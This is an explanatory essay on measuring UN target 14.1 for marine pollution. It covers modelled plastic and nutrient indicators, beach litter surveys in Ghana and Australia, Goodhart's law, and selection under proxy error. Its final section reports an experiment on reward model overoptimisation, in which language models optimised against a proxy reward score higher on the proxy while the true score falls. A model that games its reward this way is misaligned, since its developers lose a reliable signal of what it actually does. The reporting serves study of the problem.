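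This method fits poorly with the purpose of the indicators. According to UNEP's manual, the indicators for Goal 14 measure the state of the sea rather than the pressures on it, so that governments can judge whether their actions against litter have worked. The modelled series instead calculates the expected state of the sea from a pressure, the waste on land.

### The eutrophication index has the same weakness

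The nutrient half of the indicator also comes from data on land. For a river that delivers 5 kilograms of nitrogen and 3 of silica per square kilometre per day, with nitrogen as the limit, the index is:

[5 / (14 × 16) − 3 / (28 × 20)] × 106 × 12 ≈ 21.6 kilograms of carbon per square kilometre per day

The 106 is a carbon ratio. It is easy to mistake for a misprinted 10⁶, and using 10⁶ would make the answer more than 9,000 times too large.

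The index can rise without extra pollution. If the silica fell from 3 kilograms to 1 and the nitrogen stayed the same, the index would rise to about 26.1, because the diatoms would use less of the nitrogen and leave more for other algae.

According to UNEP's manual, the nutrient figures come from a model called MARINA. Much as with the river barriers, a sewage works that starts to remove more nitrogen will lower the index only when someone enters the new removal rate. But the nutrient model is far easier to check than the plastic model, because a laboratory can measure the nitrogen in a river from a few bottles of water, while plastic passes in irregular bursts, at different depths and in pieces of many different sizes.

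### What satellites can see

The other global plastic series is based on observations of the sea, using satellite images from NASA and the European Space Agency. It covers only a small part of what is in the sea, because the *SDG indicator metadata* limits it to patches of plastic more than 10 metres across, seen under cloudless skies.

Most marine plastic doesn't form patches like that. Even the Great Pacific Garbage Patch averages only 50 kilograms of plastic per square kilometre, or 0.05 grams per square metre. A satellite can miss a million bottles spread over 10 square kilometres but detect the same bottles after a current has swept them together. A rise in the number of visible patches could therefore come from more plastic, more clumping or clearer weather.

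In its manual, UNEP describes the analysis behind this series as new and recommends it for the high seas or the ocean as a whole, rather than for national figures.

Satellites detect algae better than plastic, because chlorophyll changes the colour of the water over wide areas. For each square of sea 4 kilometres wide, analysts compare the chlorophyll in a given month with the average for the same month in 2000 to 2004. They flag the squares whose increases are in the top tenth worldwide, and report the percentage of each country's waters flagged. Unlike the plastic model, this series has a baseline and responds to what happens in the water. However, the top-tenth cut-off is relative. If the analysts recalculate it each year, the series will show which countries are doing worst but will tend to hide a rise that affects all of them.

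### Why estimates of ocean plastic disagree

Some of the best-known figures differ because they count different things. UN Geneva's *Five things you need to know about ocean plastics* (2026), which summarises the UN's latest World Ocean Assessment, gives plastic waste emissions of 52.1 million tonnes a year. This figure covers waste escaping into the environment as a whole, although readers of an article about the ocean could easily take it for the amount entering the sea. Ocean Conservancy, an American environmental group, reports 24 to 35 million tonnes for 2020, but this covers all "aquatic ecosystems", including rivers and lakes. UN documents differ even for the ocean alone. *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2022* gives more than 17 million tonnes entering it in 2021, while the *SDG indicator metadata* of 2025 gives 5 to 13 million a year.

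Researchers who study the flow of plastic into the sea also count different kinds of plastic. Meijer and colleagues (2021) counted plastic that floats down rivers in pieces larger than about 5 millimetres. This excludes microplastics, plastic on riverbeds and plastic trapped behind dams, according to Our World in Data's *Probability of mismanaged plastic waste being emitted to the ocean* (2026). Weiss and colleagues (2021) counted only microplastics (pieces smaller than 5 millimetres). Kaandorp and colleagues (2023) counted pieces from 0.1 millimetres to 1.6 metres, according to Eos' *A New Census of Plastic Debris Entering the Ocean*.

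| Estimate | Million tonnes a year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Jambeck and colleagues | 4.8–12.7 | Waste from people within 50 km of the coast |
| Chassignet and colleagues (model input) | 6.5 | Coasts and inland rivers |
| Meijer and colleagues | 0.8–2.7 | Larger floating pieces from rivers |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.70 (0.13–3.8) | Land and sea sources, inferred from plastic at the sea surface |
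| Kaandorp and colleagues | about 0.5 | Plastic that floats when it enters the sea |
| Scenario using Weiss and colleagues' data | 0.031 | River microplastics, with coastal and marine sources added in proportion |

The last row is a scenario from Zhang and colleagues. Their highest scenario, which used river data from Lebreton and colleagues, came to 7.1 million tonnes, about 230 times the figure in that row. Piece size explains very little of that gap, because microplastics made up 41 to 48 per cent of the weight of plastic in river samples. Adding the larger pieces would only slightly more than double the lowest figure.

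Method explains more of the difference between the estimates. Jambeck and colleagues calculated how much plastic enters the sea from land by multiplying population and waste figures. Zhang and colleagues inferred emissions from plastic caught in nets at the sea surface between 2000 and 2015. They simulated the drift of plastic since 1950 under three emission scenarios, with many settings for stranding, sinking and breaking up, and looked for the emissions that best matched the catches. The high scenario gave too much plastic at 86 per cent of the comparison points, and the low scenario gave too little at 94 per cent. The middle scenario, at 0.68 million tonnes, was too high about as often as it was too low.

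The Florida State model's input of 6.5 million tonnes is about nine times Zhang and colleagues' best estimate and above their 95 per cent range. Chassignet and Xu also co-wrote that later study, so the difference is not a dispute between rival research groups.

Working backwards has a weakness too, because different inflows can produce the same amount of floating plastic, depending on how long it stays at the surface. Three million tonnes at the surface could come from an inflow of 6 million tonnes a year if plastic stays there for six months, or from half a million tonnes a year if it stays for six years. Kaandorp and colleagues chose a small inflow and a long stay. Standard nets also miss pieces smaller than 0.33 millimetres, as Zhang and colleagues note.

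Chassignet and colleagues reviewed four estimates that work forwards from waste on land, including Jambeck's, and found them consistent. They added that this is unsurprising, because all four start from the same waste database and use similar methods. If that database is wrong, all four will be wrong in the same direction, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate.

The total amount of plastic in the sea is just as hard to estimate. Kaandorp and colleagues estimated 3.2 million tonnes in 2020, counting only plastic that was buoyant to begin with. *Global environmental plastic dispersal under OECD policy scenarios toward 2060* (Sonke, Koenig and colleagues, 2025) puts the whole marine pool at 263 million tonnes in 2015. These estimates can both be right if nearly all the plastic has left the surface. That is consistent with the World Ocean Assessment, which, UN Geneva reports,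 found that floating and beach plastic make up only 3 to 4 per cent of the total. The share was higher in the Florida State model, where about a quarter of the plastic Kenya released over ten years was still floating or on a beach at the end. Older plastic has had longer to sink, which would account for some of the difference.

A 2025 study in *Nature* by ten Hietbrink and colleagues measured nanoplastics, particles less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, which most budgets had ignored. They took samples at 12 places in the North Atlantic and estimated that the upper layer of its temperate and subtropical waters holds 27 million tonnes of these particles. The true figure could be much lower, because 12 places is a small sample for such a large area. If the estimate is even roughly right, the nanoplastic in part of one ocean weighs several times more than Kaandorp and colleagues' worldwide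 total for plastic that started out buoyant, and some of the plastic that the Florida State model removes as decayed is still in the water.

### The case for using a model anyway

Surveys will never cover every coast, and many countries have hardly any survey data. A model produces figures for every country by the same method, so a small island state can at least see whether its litter is likely to come from its own towns or from across the ocean. People can also use a model to estimate what would happen if one country halved its waste, which they can't do with a survey.

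Errors in the total also matter least when the model is used to trace where plastic came from. Particles don't affect one another, so if the model overstated every country's waste tenfold, Tanzania's share of the plastic on Kenyan beaches would still be 38 per cent. The shares would be wrong only if the errors differed between countries. They probably do, since Chassignet and colleagues note that data on waste are particularly scarce outside cities, and some countries are much more rural than others. The Kenyan bottle count is troubling because it conflicts with the model's estimate of a share, which should be one of the model's more reliable results.

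Surveyors can also use models to choose where to send ships to check for plastic. The Florida State simulation shows high concentrations in the northern Indian Ocean and in the seas between the Indian and Pacific oceans, where its builders knew of no direct observations.

In *A Global Data and Information Platform to Monitor Marine Litter* (Smail, Campbell and colleagues, 2022), UNEP staff and ocean scientists describe simulations as the only source that covers all places and times continuously. They add that the results depend on how well the simulation represents the physics, and call field observations "vital" for checking both models and satellites. It therefore seems right to use models alongside surveys rather than in place of them.

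### What would validate the model

In the UN's procedure, "validation" means only that national statistical offices review the modelled figures and may replace them with their own. An office may well notice that its country's waste statistics are out of date, but it cannot tell whether the model is right that plastic from Dar es Salaam drifts to Mombasa.

A scientific test needs observations that nobody used to build or adjust the model. The obvious test of the model's estimates of where plastic comes from is to repeat the Kenyan bottle count in many countries, as COAPS recommends. Surveyors should favour remote shores, where few bottles come from visitors, and the modellers should publish their predictions before the counts begin.

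A model can place the garbage patches exactly where ships find them and still be wrong about the total amount of plastic by a factor of 100, because currents gather plastic in the same places however much of it there is. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the three scenarios explained 33 to 38 per cent of the variation in observed concentrations, although the highest had about 230 times the emissions of the lowest. Only measured weights of plastic from the surface, the water below it and the seabed can show whether a modelled total is right.

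Some of the data for a broader test may already exist. Mongabay reports that a study in *One Earth* combined 5,300 shoreline litter surveys from 112 nations. The study sorted litter by use, such as food packaging, so its index cannot test where the litter came from. The underlying counts might test where litter piles up, if the survey methods are similar enough to compare.

The most useful test for target 14.1 would be whether the model can detect a change. Researchers could measure the plastic in a river for a year before and a year after the city upstream installs barriers, put both figures into the model, and compare the predicted drop on nearby beaches with the real one. This test isn't possible on a global scale yet because there is no agreed change for a model to reproduce. According to a 2021 review that Chassignet and colleagues cite, surveys have not found a trend in marine litter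 that is consistent everywhere.

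## What countries count on beaches and what the UN has reported

Countries that collect their own data on marine plastic for indicator 14.1.1, instead of relying on the particle model, mostly count litter on beaches. According to the *SDG indicator metadata*, this is the data countries most often have, and volunteers can help collect it. Countries may also report plastic at the surface, deeper in the water or on the seabed, but measuring it there takes ships, nets or divers.

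### From a strip of sand to a national average

Surveyors mark out a strip of beach, count the plastic on it and divide by the area to get a density. The raw count depends partly on how much ground people cover. On Kambiri beach, on the shore of Lake Malawi, volunteers picked up about 90,000 pieces of litter in 2015 and more than 175,000 in 2016. The count nearly doubled, but *Collection of Anthropogenic Litter from the Shores of Lake Malawi* reports densities of 0.89 and 1.11 items per square metre, a rise of about a quarter.

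Averaging over beaches is harder to get right. Suppose a country has 100 kilometres of city beach and 900 kilometres of remote beach. Volunteers survey nine city beaches, which average 60 items per 100 square metres, and one remote beach, which has 20. The plain average of the ten surveys is 56, but weighting each type of beach by its length gives 24. Even with accurate counts, the plain average is more than twice as high because nine of the ten surveys were on city beaches. The geospatial model that UNEP recommends does this weighting in a more elaborate way, but in this country it would still depend on a single survey for 90% of the coast.

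If a country sends no count, UNEP leaves the gap. It doesn't estimate missing values for the data that countries are supposed to supply.

The UN's 2025 metadata gives beach litter per 100 square metres, while the list of series on UNEP's *SDG 14* page gives it per square kilometre. A density of 40 items per 100 square metres is the same as 400,000 per square kilometre, or 0.4 per square metre. The large figures per square kilometre are scaled up from smaller counts, since a beach 20 metres wide would have to be 50 kilometres long to cover one square kilometre.

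The European Union counts items by length of beach instead. Its threshold for a coast in good condition is 20 items per 100 metres, according to *Marine Strategy Monitoring*, a page from Italy's environmental research institute, ISPRA. That equals 1 item per 100 square metres on a beach 20 metres wide, but 0.4 on a beach 50 metres wide, so converting the European figures to items per area requires the width of each beach.

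### Ghana

Ghana had no figure of its own for plastic debris density until 2021. According to the University of New South Wales (UNSW), it then became the first country to report the indicator from citizen science, which is research that members of the public take part in. Participants recorded what they picked up during the International Coastal Cleanup, a worldwide programme that Ocean Conservancy runs.

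The volunteers had not collected their data for the UN, so Ghana's statistical service and environmental protection agency reviewed the records with UNEP, Ocean Conservancy and local clean-up groups. They sorted the items into plastic and other materials, and accepted only years with more than one clean-up. They left out 2018 because a microplastics study that year had recorded more than 72 million pieces, which would have distorted the series. In September 2021 the results went into the global SDG database, where they replaced UNEP's earlier estimates for 2016 and 2017.

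The last column of this table, which is not part of the official series, leaves out two categories, "plastic pieces" and "foam pieces".

| Year | Clean-ups | Volunteers | Length cleaned (km) | Reported plastic items per m² | Without fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 1,757 | 30.7 | 34 | 33 |
| 2017 | 7 | 1,873 | 27.8 | 57 | 55 |
| 2019 | 11 | 7,864 | 38.8 | 180 | 48 |
| 2020 | 3 | 1,615 | 12.2 | 152 | 61 |

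The recorded density of plastic on Ghana's beaches more than quadrupled in four years. Most of the rise came between 2017 and 2019, and fragments account for all of it. Volunteers recorded about 38,000 pieces of plastic and foam in 2017 and 5.1 million in 2019, while the density of everything else fell slightly. It seems likelier that volunteers began to pick up or write down small pieces they had previously ignored than that the beaches filled up with fragments in two years.

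The densities are probably far too high. The volunteers had recorded how far they walked but not how wide a strip they cleaned, so the Ghanaian team assumed a width of 1 metre. Some survey handbooks use that width for a single surveyor searching a marked strip, but in 2019 there were about 200 volunteers for every kilometre of beach. If they covered a strip 20 metres wide, the density was 9 items per square metre rather than 180. That would be within the range of 2 to 10 that the Lake Malawi study cites for the coast of Chile.

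An error in the width would not distort the trend if it stayed the same from year to year. It probably changed, because the number of volunteers per kilometre tripled between 2017 and 2019, and a larger group is likely to spread further across the sand. More people can also pick up more of the litter. Of the two clean-ups in 2016, one with two people found 0.19 items per square metre and one with 1,755 people found 36.

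A few sites also dominate the average. In 2019, two of the eleven clean-ups covered about a sixth of the total length cleaned but collected more than half of the plastic. The median density was 39 items per square metre in 2017 and 48 in 2019, a much smaller rise than the official average shows. Local groups had chosen the sites because they were easy to reach or badly littered, and in 2020 the sites covered 12 kilometres of a 550-kilometre coast.

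The exercise was still worth doing. It cost little compared with a new national survey, and the Ghanaian team acknowledged that the width was an imperfect approximation. Ocean Conservancy changed its data card so that volunteers now record the area they clean. Ghana used the results in its 2022 progress review for the UN and planned to use them in drafting its coastal policy. This is decent evidence that an official indicator creates demand for data, but it doesn't justify using the 2016 figure as a baseline.

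In New Zealand, by contrast, a charity designed its beach surveys with the environment ministry and the national statistical office, so the method suited official statistics from the start. This costs more and takes longer, but nobody has to estimate beach widths afterwards.

### Australia

Australian researchers had much better records. The charity Tangaroa Blue Foundation manages the Australian Marine Debris Initiative, a database of submissions from more than 1,400 organisations. Some groups return to the same beach every month.

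Gacutan, Tait and colleagues (2024), in *Citizen science supports national reporting of a Sustainable Development Goal indicator*, filtered these records for quality and fit with the UN's guidance. This left 3,144 clean-ups and surveys at 538 sites between 2014 and 2019, about six visits per site. The national average ranged from 0.155 to 0.279 plastic items per square metre (155,000 to 279,000 per square kilometre).

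Regional figures varied much more. In 2018 Cape York, in the far north of Queensland, had 3.74 items per square metre, 18 times the national average for that year, according to Tangaroa Blue Foundation's *Citizen Science* (2024). Remote areas and major cities were generally above the average, and the areas in between had the least plastic.

The filtering made the estimate more consistent but narrower. According to UNSW, the team used only sandy beaches facing the open ocean, which excludes beaches on estuaries and rivers, where a lot of city litter arrives. Rocky shores and mangroves are also missing. In an earlier analysis of Australian clean-up records, researchers dropped 21 per cent of events for poor data quality and another 42 per cent to keep only ocean-facing sandy beaches. They found no significant differences between the results of government staff, charities and schools that had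 surveyed the same site, which is reassuring about data collected by volunteers.

Ghana's official density for 2019 is more than 600 times Australia's highest national average, but this does not mean its beaches are 600 times dirtier, because the two countries produced their figures differently. Ghana's figure rests on an assumed width and on mass clean-ups at littered sites, while Australia's comes from filtered records of repeat visits. Tangaroa Blue Foundation warns that the indicator is hard to compare between countries. The 0.19 items per square metre that the two Ghanaian volunteers found is well within the Australian range.

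The Australian figures show only that the country could report the indicator. Its most recent national SDG progress report, from 2020, left out marine pollution, according to UNSW's *Helping Australia reach sustainability targets through citizen science*.

### Fragments, remote beaches and foreign bottles

An item count depends on how far the plastic has broken up. When waves break one bottle into fifty pieces, the count can rise by 49 although the amount of plastic is the same. *Significant plastic accumulation on the Cocos (Keeling) Islands, Australia* (Lavers, Dicks and colleagues, 2019) estimates that the island group, 2,100 kilometres off the Australian coast, held 414 million items weighing 238 tonnes, an average of just over half a gram each. With items that small, the minimum size that surveyors pick up can determine the result.

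Lavers and colleagues also dug into the sand and searched the vegetation behind the beach, places that a surface count leaves out. The islands are far from any city, so surveys confined to convenient beaches would have missed all of this debris. Such surveys can also overstate a country's litter if volunteers go where it is thickest. The direction of the error depends on the country, so no standard correction will fix it.

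The figure also depends on which items a country classifies as plastic. In the Ghanaian data, fishing nets, ropes and buoys are classed as non-plastic, although most are now made from synthetic materials. There may have been a good reason for this, since the Ghanaian team had checked each category against local products, but a country that classified nets as plastic would get a different figure from the same beach.

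A density figure doesn't show where the litter came from. Tangaroa Blue Foundation told a parliamentary inquiry that most of the debris it collects in remote Australia arrives on ocean currents from other countries, according to Parliament of Australia's *The environmental impacts of plastic pollution in oceans and waterways*. CSIRO, the national science agency, says that much coastal debris comes from inland areas nearby. Both can be right, because CSIRO was looking at towns and cities. An effective ban on plastic bags might reduce litter a lot in Sydney and very little in Cape York, and the national average would hide that difference.

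Labels are weaker evidence of origin than they seem, because a label shows where a drink was probably sold but not where the bottle entered the water. A volunteer group in Victoria told the same inquiry that it found more foreign-labelled bottles and food packaging than Australian-branded litter, and it suspected international ships were the source.

Some materials are easier to trace. On the east coast of Tasmania, 71 per cent of the items surveyors found were glass and 11 per cent were plastic. Broken glass doesn't float, so *Differentiating littering, urban runoff and marine transport as sources of marine debris* attributes it to people on the shore.

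### Less pollution or more cleaning

How often volunteers clean a beach affects how much litter they count. Suppose the tide leaves 10 new plastic items a month on every 100 square metres. Volunteers who clear the beach once a year find 120 items on each 100 square metres. If they start coming every month, they find 10, so the count falls by 92 per cent even though just as much plastic is arriving.

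Dividing each count by the time since the last clean-up gives 10 items a month in both cases, which is closer to what a government wants to know. The correction is rougher on a real beach, where the tide carries some litter away and sand buries some. Volunteers who clean once a year might therefore find only 60 items, or 5 a month, and switching to monthly cleaning would make pollution appear to double. The correction also fails when surveyors don't know about every clean-up. In Ghana, one group may have cleaned a beach just after another group whose haul was never recorded in the database.

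According to Tangaroa Blue Foundation, Gacutan and colleagues accounted for cleaning by using statistical models to examine how litter density related to the frequency of clean-ups. This requires repeated visits to the same sites.

More cleaning is a real benefit because it removes plastic from the beach, some of which would otherwise have washed back out to sea. But target 14.1 commits governments to "prevent" pollution as well as reduce it, and clean-ups don't prevent it. So a falling beach count alone is good evidence that the beach is cleaner, but weak evidence that less plastic is entering the sea.

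The mix of items can help separate the effect of a ban from that of extra cleaning. Volunteers pick up both bags and bottle caps, but a ban on bags affects only bags, so if bags become scarcer while bottle caps stay level, extra cleaning is a poor explanation. Australia should be able to try this because its database sorts plastic into 72 categories. UNSW points out that most of the country's measures against plastic came after the study period, so the figures for 2014 to 2019 can serve as a baseline.

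### What the UN has published

Each year the UN Statistics Division compiles an extended report on every goal from short accounts that the custodian agencies write about their indicators. UNEP's account of 14.1.1 in *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2024* (2024) covered nutrients but not plastic. It presented simulations of the eutrophication index for 66 large coastal regions of the sea. The text gives the years as 2000 and 2015, but the chart's caption gives 2000 and 2010. Either way, the regional comparison includes no year after governments adopted the target. The best result it reported was a fall in the North Sea's index from 13 to 5 between 2000 and 2015.

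UNEP supplied no account of the indicator for 2025, the deadline year. The entry in the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2025* (2025) contains only the target and the names of the indicator and the agency. The entry in the Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) contains no more.

An entry may be blank even when data exist. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization supplied nothing on fish stocks in 2025, although it published figures in 2024 and 2026. The entries on managing marine areas and on illegal fishing were filled in 2025 but blank in 2026. UNEP may have had figures but lacked the time to write about them, though it did take part in the 2025 exercise by sending an account of marine planning.

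The UN's shorter summaries don't report progress on target 14.1 either. The UN Statistics Division's *Life below water*, the Goal 14 page of the main 2026 report, covers treaties, protected areas, acidity and fisheries, but gives no result for the target. UN DESA's own page for the goal has progress notes for five of the ten targets, but none for 14.1.

The SDG database contains beach counts. The series in Our World in Data's *Beach litter* (2026) runs from 2015 to 2023. Our World in Data downloaded it in August 2024 and was still showing that copy in May 2026, so the UN may have added later years. UNSW gives no figure for how many countries have reported on the indicator, saying only that "few" have and that fewer still have done so systematically.

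The number of countries in the database could overstate how many governments have done their own counts. The database included values for Ghana that UNEP had calculated from clean-up records and that Ghanaian officials had not yet checked. The series begins in 2015, but UNEP did not plan to collect data from governments until 2023.

### Whether governments met target 14.1

This evidence is not enough to determine whether governments met the target. More beach counts alone would not be enough either, because governments never agreed on a threshold or a starting year. EU countries did agree on a limit of 20 litter items per 100 metres of beach, though agreement is easier among 27 governments with shared institutions than among 193.

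The available counts give little reason to think that plastic fell significantly. The density on Ghana's beaches rose between 2016 and 2020, whether or not fragments are counted. Australia's average fluctuated, and its published estimates stop six years before the deadline. However, Ghana's methods changed too much for its rise to prove failure, and two countries can't represent the world. It is therefore fairer to say that the target has not been shown to have been met than to say that it was missed.

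Some countries could measure whether their beaches have less plastic than before. Australian surveyors, for example, could return to the beaches they visited between 2014 and 2019, use the same method, and allow for how often people clean them. That would show whether Australia's ocean beaches have become cleaner, but not whether there is less plastic in the water or on the seabed.

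## Goodhart's law and the failures mistaken for it

A Goodhart effect occurs when a proxy tracks its target, somebody starts to optimise the proxy, and the link between them weakens as a result. People often blame Goodhart's law when an official number turns out to be a poor guide to what they care about, even if the cause is different. Modelled plastic density, for example, is a poor guide to whether there is less plastic in the sea, but it may never have been a good one, and it is not obvious that anyone has tried to optimise it.

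### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks tried to control inflation by steering the amount of money in the economy. Money can be counted in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships with income had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the chosen measures. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...".

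In *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), Goodhart describes Britain's experience with the system it adopted in 1971 as "troublesome and at times unhappy". In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), a repost of his own account, he calls the remark that became the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation.

The breakdown could have had causes other than pressure. The oil shock and property crash of 1973–74 disturbed monetary relationships in general, but that doesn't explain why the chosen measures did worst. Luck might explain it, because a measure that a bank picks for its record probably owes that record partly to luck. Its reliability would then tend to drop more than that of the others, even if the bank left it alone. The clearest sign of pressure would be that the chosen measures ended up less reliable than the rejected ones.

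The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader claim about government statistics in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it will be "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to ...".

His example of the police shows both. Some American departments came under pressure to solve a higher share of recorded crimes. Officers could raise the share by not recording a complaint until they had solved it, which made the statistic misleading. They could also offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, sometimes including ones he had probably not committed, which undermined justice itself. Campbell also cites Soviet factories, which made the largest nails when their output was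 judged by weight and the smallest when it was judged by number. A beach-cleaning contractor could likewise favor fishing nets if judged by weight and bottle caps if judged by number. Campbell took such cases seriously but called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal".

The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 article on audit in British universities. According to McIntyre (2000), she was following the work of Keith Hoskin. Her "target" is a number that people try to hit, such as 20 litter items per 100 metres of beach, rather than the outcome behind it. Her wording is easier to remember than Goodhart's, but it does not explain why the measure gets worse, and it suggests that the measure loses all its value when the loss may be slight. People who quote it also tend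 to overlook the word "ceases", which limits the claim to measures that were good to begin with.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimisation that makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse, and describes four ways this can happen. The marine examples here are hypothetical.

In **regressional** Goodhart, selecting for a good proxy score also selects for error. Suppose a government surveys 1,000 beaches once and gives awards to the ten with the least litter. Some of the ten are usually clean, while others had their litter washed away by the tide the night before. Even if nobody cheats or changes anything, the ten will on average have more litter at the next survey, though probably still less than a typical beach.

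**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when a proxy's usual relationship with the goal does not hold at extreme values of the proxy. Suppose a government wants to remove as much plastic as it can by weight, but has only item counts. On ordinary beaches more items mean more weight, so it sends crews to the beaches with the highest counts. Those beaches turn out to be covered in tiny fragments, and the crews pick up a million pieces that together weigh very little. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. People may have learned too simple a rule from ordinary cases, or the world may work differently at the extremes.

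In the **causal** form of Goodhart's law, an intervention changes the proxy without changing the goal. Suppose a council installs a floating boom just off the beach that surveyors visit. Litter stops washing ashore and the count drops to almost nothing, but the plastic is still in the water. The beach count reflected plastic in the sea only because that plastic could drift ashore, which the boom now prevents.

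In **adversarial** Goodhart, other people exploit the proxy for their own aims. For example, if a port pays fishing crews for each kilogram of plastic they bring back, some crews might load household rubbish before they sail. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story they treat as doubtful, in which people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

The same act can fall under different headings depending on who does it. Cleaning a beach just before a survey is causal if the ministry that relies on the count does it without realising how it affects the figure, and adversarial if a hotel owner does it to win the ministry's award.

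*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online critique of the scheme, objects that the regressional kind does not seem to be what the original law was about and that including it makes the term very broad. The objection has some merit, because Goodhart described a regularity that broke, whereas regressional error is there before anyone selects anything. But central banks chose their measures for past performance, so some of what Goodhart saw in 1975 may have been regressional. It seems best to keep the category and treat it as the mildest of the four.

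### How much selection exaggerates

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Write the proxy as the target plus an error:

P = T + E

Suppose T and E are independent and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A proxy score of 4 is unusually high, so T and E are probably both high. Because they have the same distribution, each contributes half of the score on average, so the expected value of the target is 2.

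Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for normal distributions. When both means are 0, it is:

Expected T = P × Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

With both variances at 1, a score of 4 gives an estimate of 4 × 1/2 = 2. If the error's variance were 1/4 instead, the estimate would be 3.2, and if it were 3, the estimate would be 1.

The true value varies around the expected one. With both variances at 1, about two thirds of the things that score 4 have a target value between 1.3 and 2.7. The expected target value is 2 for a score of 4 and 3 for a score of 6. Under these assumptions a higher proxy always means a higher expected target, so choosing the top scorer is still the right decision, although it would be a mistake to treat its score as its target value.

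Manheim and Garrabrant write that nobody can avoid this effect, while *Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, calls it probably the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat. Both are right, because every imperfect proxy has this shortfall, but anyone who knows the two variances can correct for it in advance.

### Why heavy-tailed errors are worse

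The mean and variance of the error are not enough to tell how bad the problem is. Suppose the errors come from data entry, so that 99 records out of 100 have no error and the remaining one has a score that is off by 10 points, as often up as down. The error still has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but selection now works very differently.

| Keep everything that scores above | Average target value, normal errors | Average target value, rare large errors |
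|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 0.0 |

With rare large errors, mild selection works better than before because most scores are exactly right. Strict selection is useless because a true value above 6 occurs in about one record in a billion, while an upward error of 10 points occurs in one in 200. Nearly every score above 6 therefore belongs to an ordinary case with a 10-point error.

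This invented example roughly imitates a heavy-tailed distribution, in which errors have no size limit and the chance of a very large one shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Litter data contain values a bit like this, such as the microplastics count that led the Ghanaian team to leave out 2018.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation of the proxy does nothing for the goal, from a strong one, under which it harms the goal. They analyse several kinds of error. If the errors are normally distributed, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers fades towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the goal has an upper limit and the errors follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution, the goal first rises as selection gets stricter, then falls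 back to its level without selection.

By their rule of thumb, if a proxy has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal and its errors are heavy-tailed, selecting more strictly than the top 14 per cent may do harm. With such errors, selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normally distributed, their formula implies that a correlation of 0.99 would still be useful for picking the best one in about 50 billion.

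How well a proxy works depends on how the tail of the error compares with the tail of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the proxy works very well at the top if the best cases are more extreme than the largest errors. Most of their results assume that the error is independent of the goal. When they drop that assumption, they can construct a case in which optimising the proxy makes the goal worse without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) sets out to formalise the law without assuming independence.

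### Measuring the effect in reward models

In 2022, Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured a Goodhart effect by optimising a proxy increasingly hard and tracking what happened to its target. Their proxy was a reward model, a standard part of training a chatbot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the developer then optimises the chatbot for the reward model's score.

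Human judgements are expensive, so the team replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. For every answer, they could then see both the proxy score they were optimising and the gold score they cared about.

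They optimised for the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to the same question and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. In reinforcement learning, the developer adjusts the model to make answers with high proxy scores more likely. They measured the amount of optimisation with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the optimised system gives every answer with the same probability as the original and grows as the probabilities move apart. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000.

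With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the average gold score:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the improvement in gold score over the original language model. The coefficient α reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly further optimisation reduces the gain. Both depend on the proxy model and the optimisation method. The gold score starts to fall after d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning, the points where the slope of R is zero.

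With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n improves by at most 1.25. This peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking from about 1,400 answers per question. The improvement is back to zero at d = 5, but reaching that point would take about 200 billion answers per question. The number of answers required therefore keeps optimization by best-of-n fairly mild. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because the developer can keep training.

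The proxy score kept rising after the gold score began to fall. The best-of-n result is the strongest part of the experiment, because Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers and then found that it predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is a bit less satisfying because its slope is infinite at zero, so it cannot be right for very small amounts of optimisation, as they acknowledge.

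Larger proxy models were more reliable under optimisation, as were those trained on more comparisons, but models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Optimising a larger language model did not make the problem worse. A penalty on KL divergence did not help much. It had about the same effect as stopping the training early, though this result might depend on the experiment's settings.

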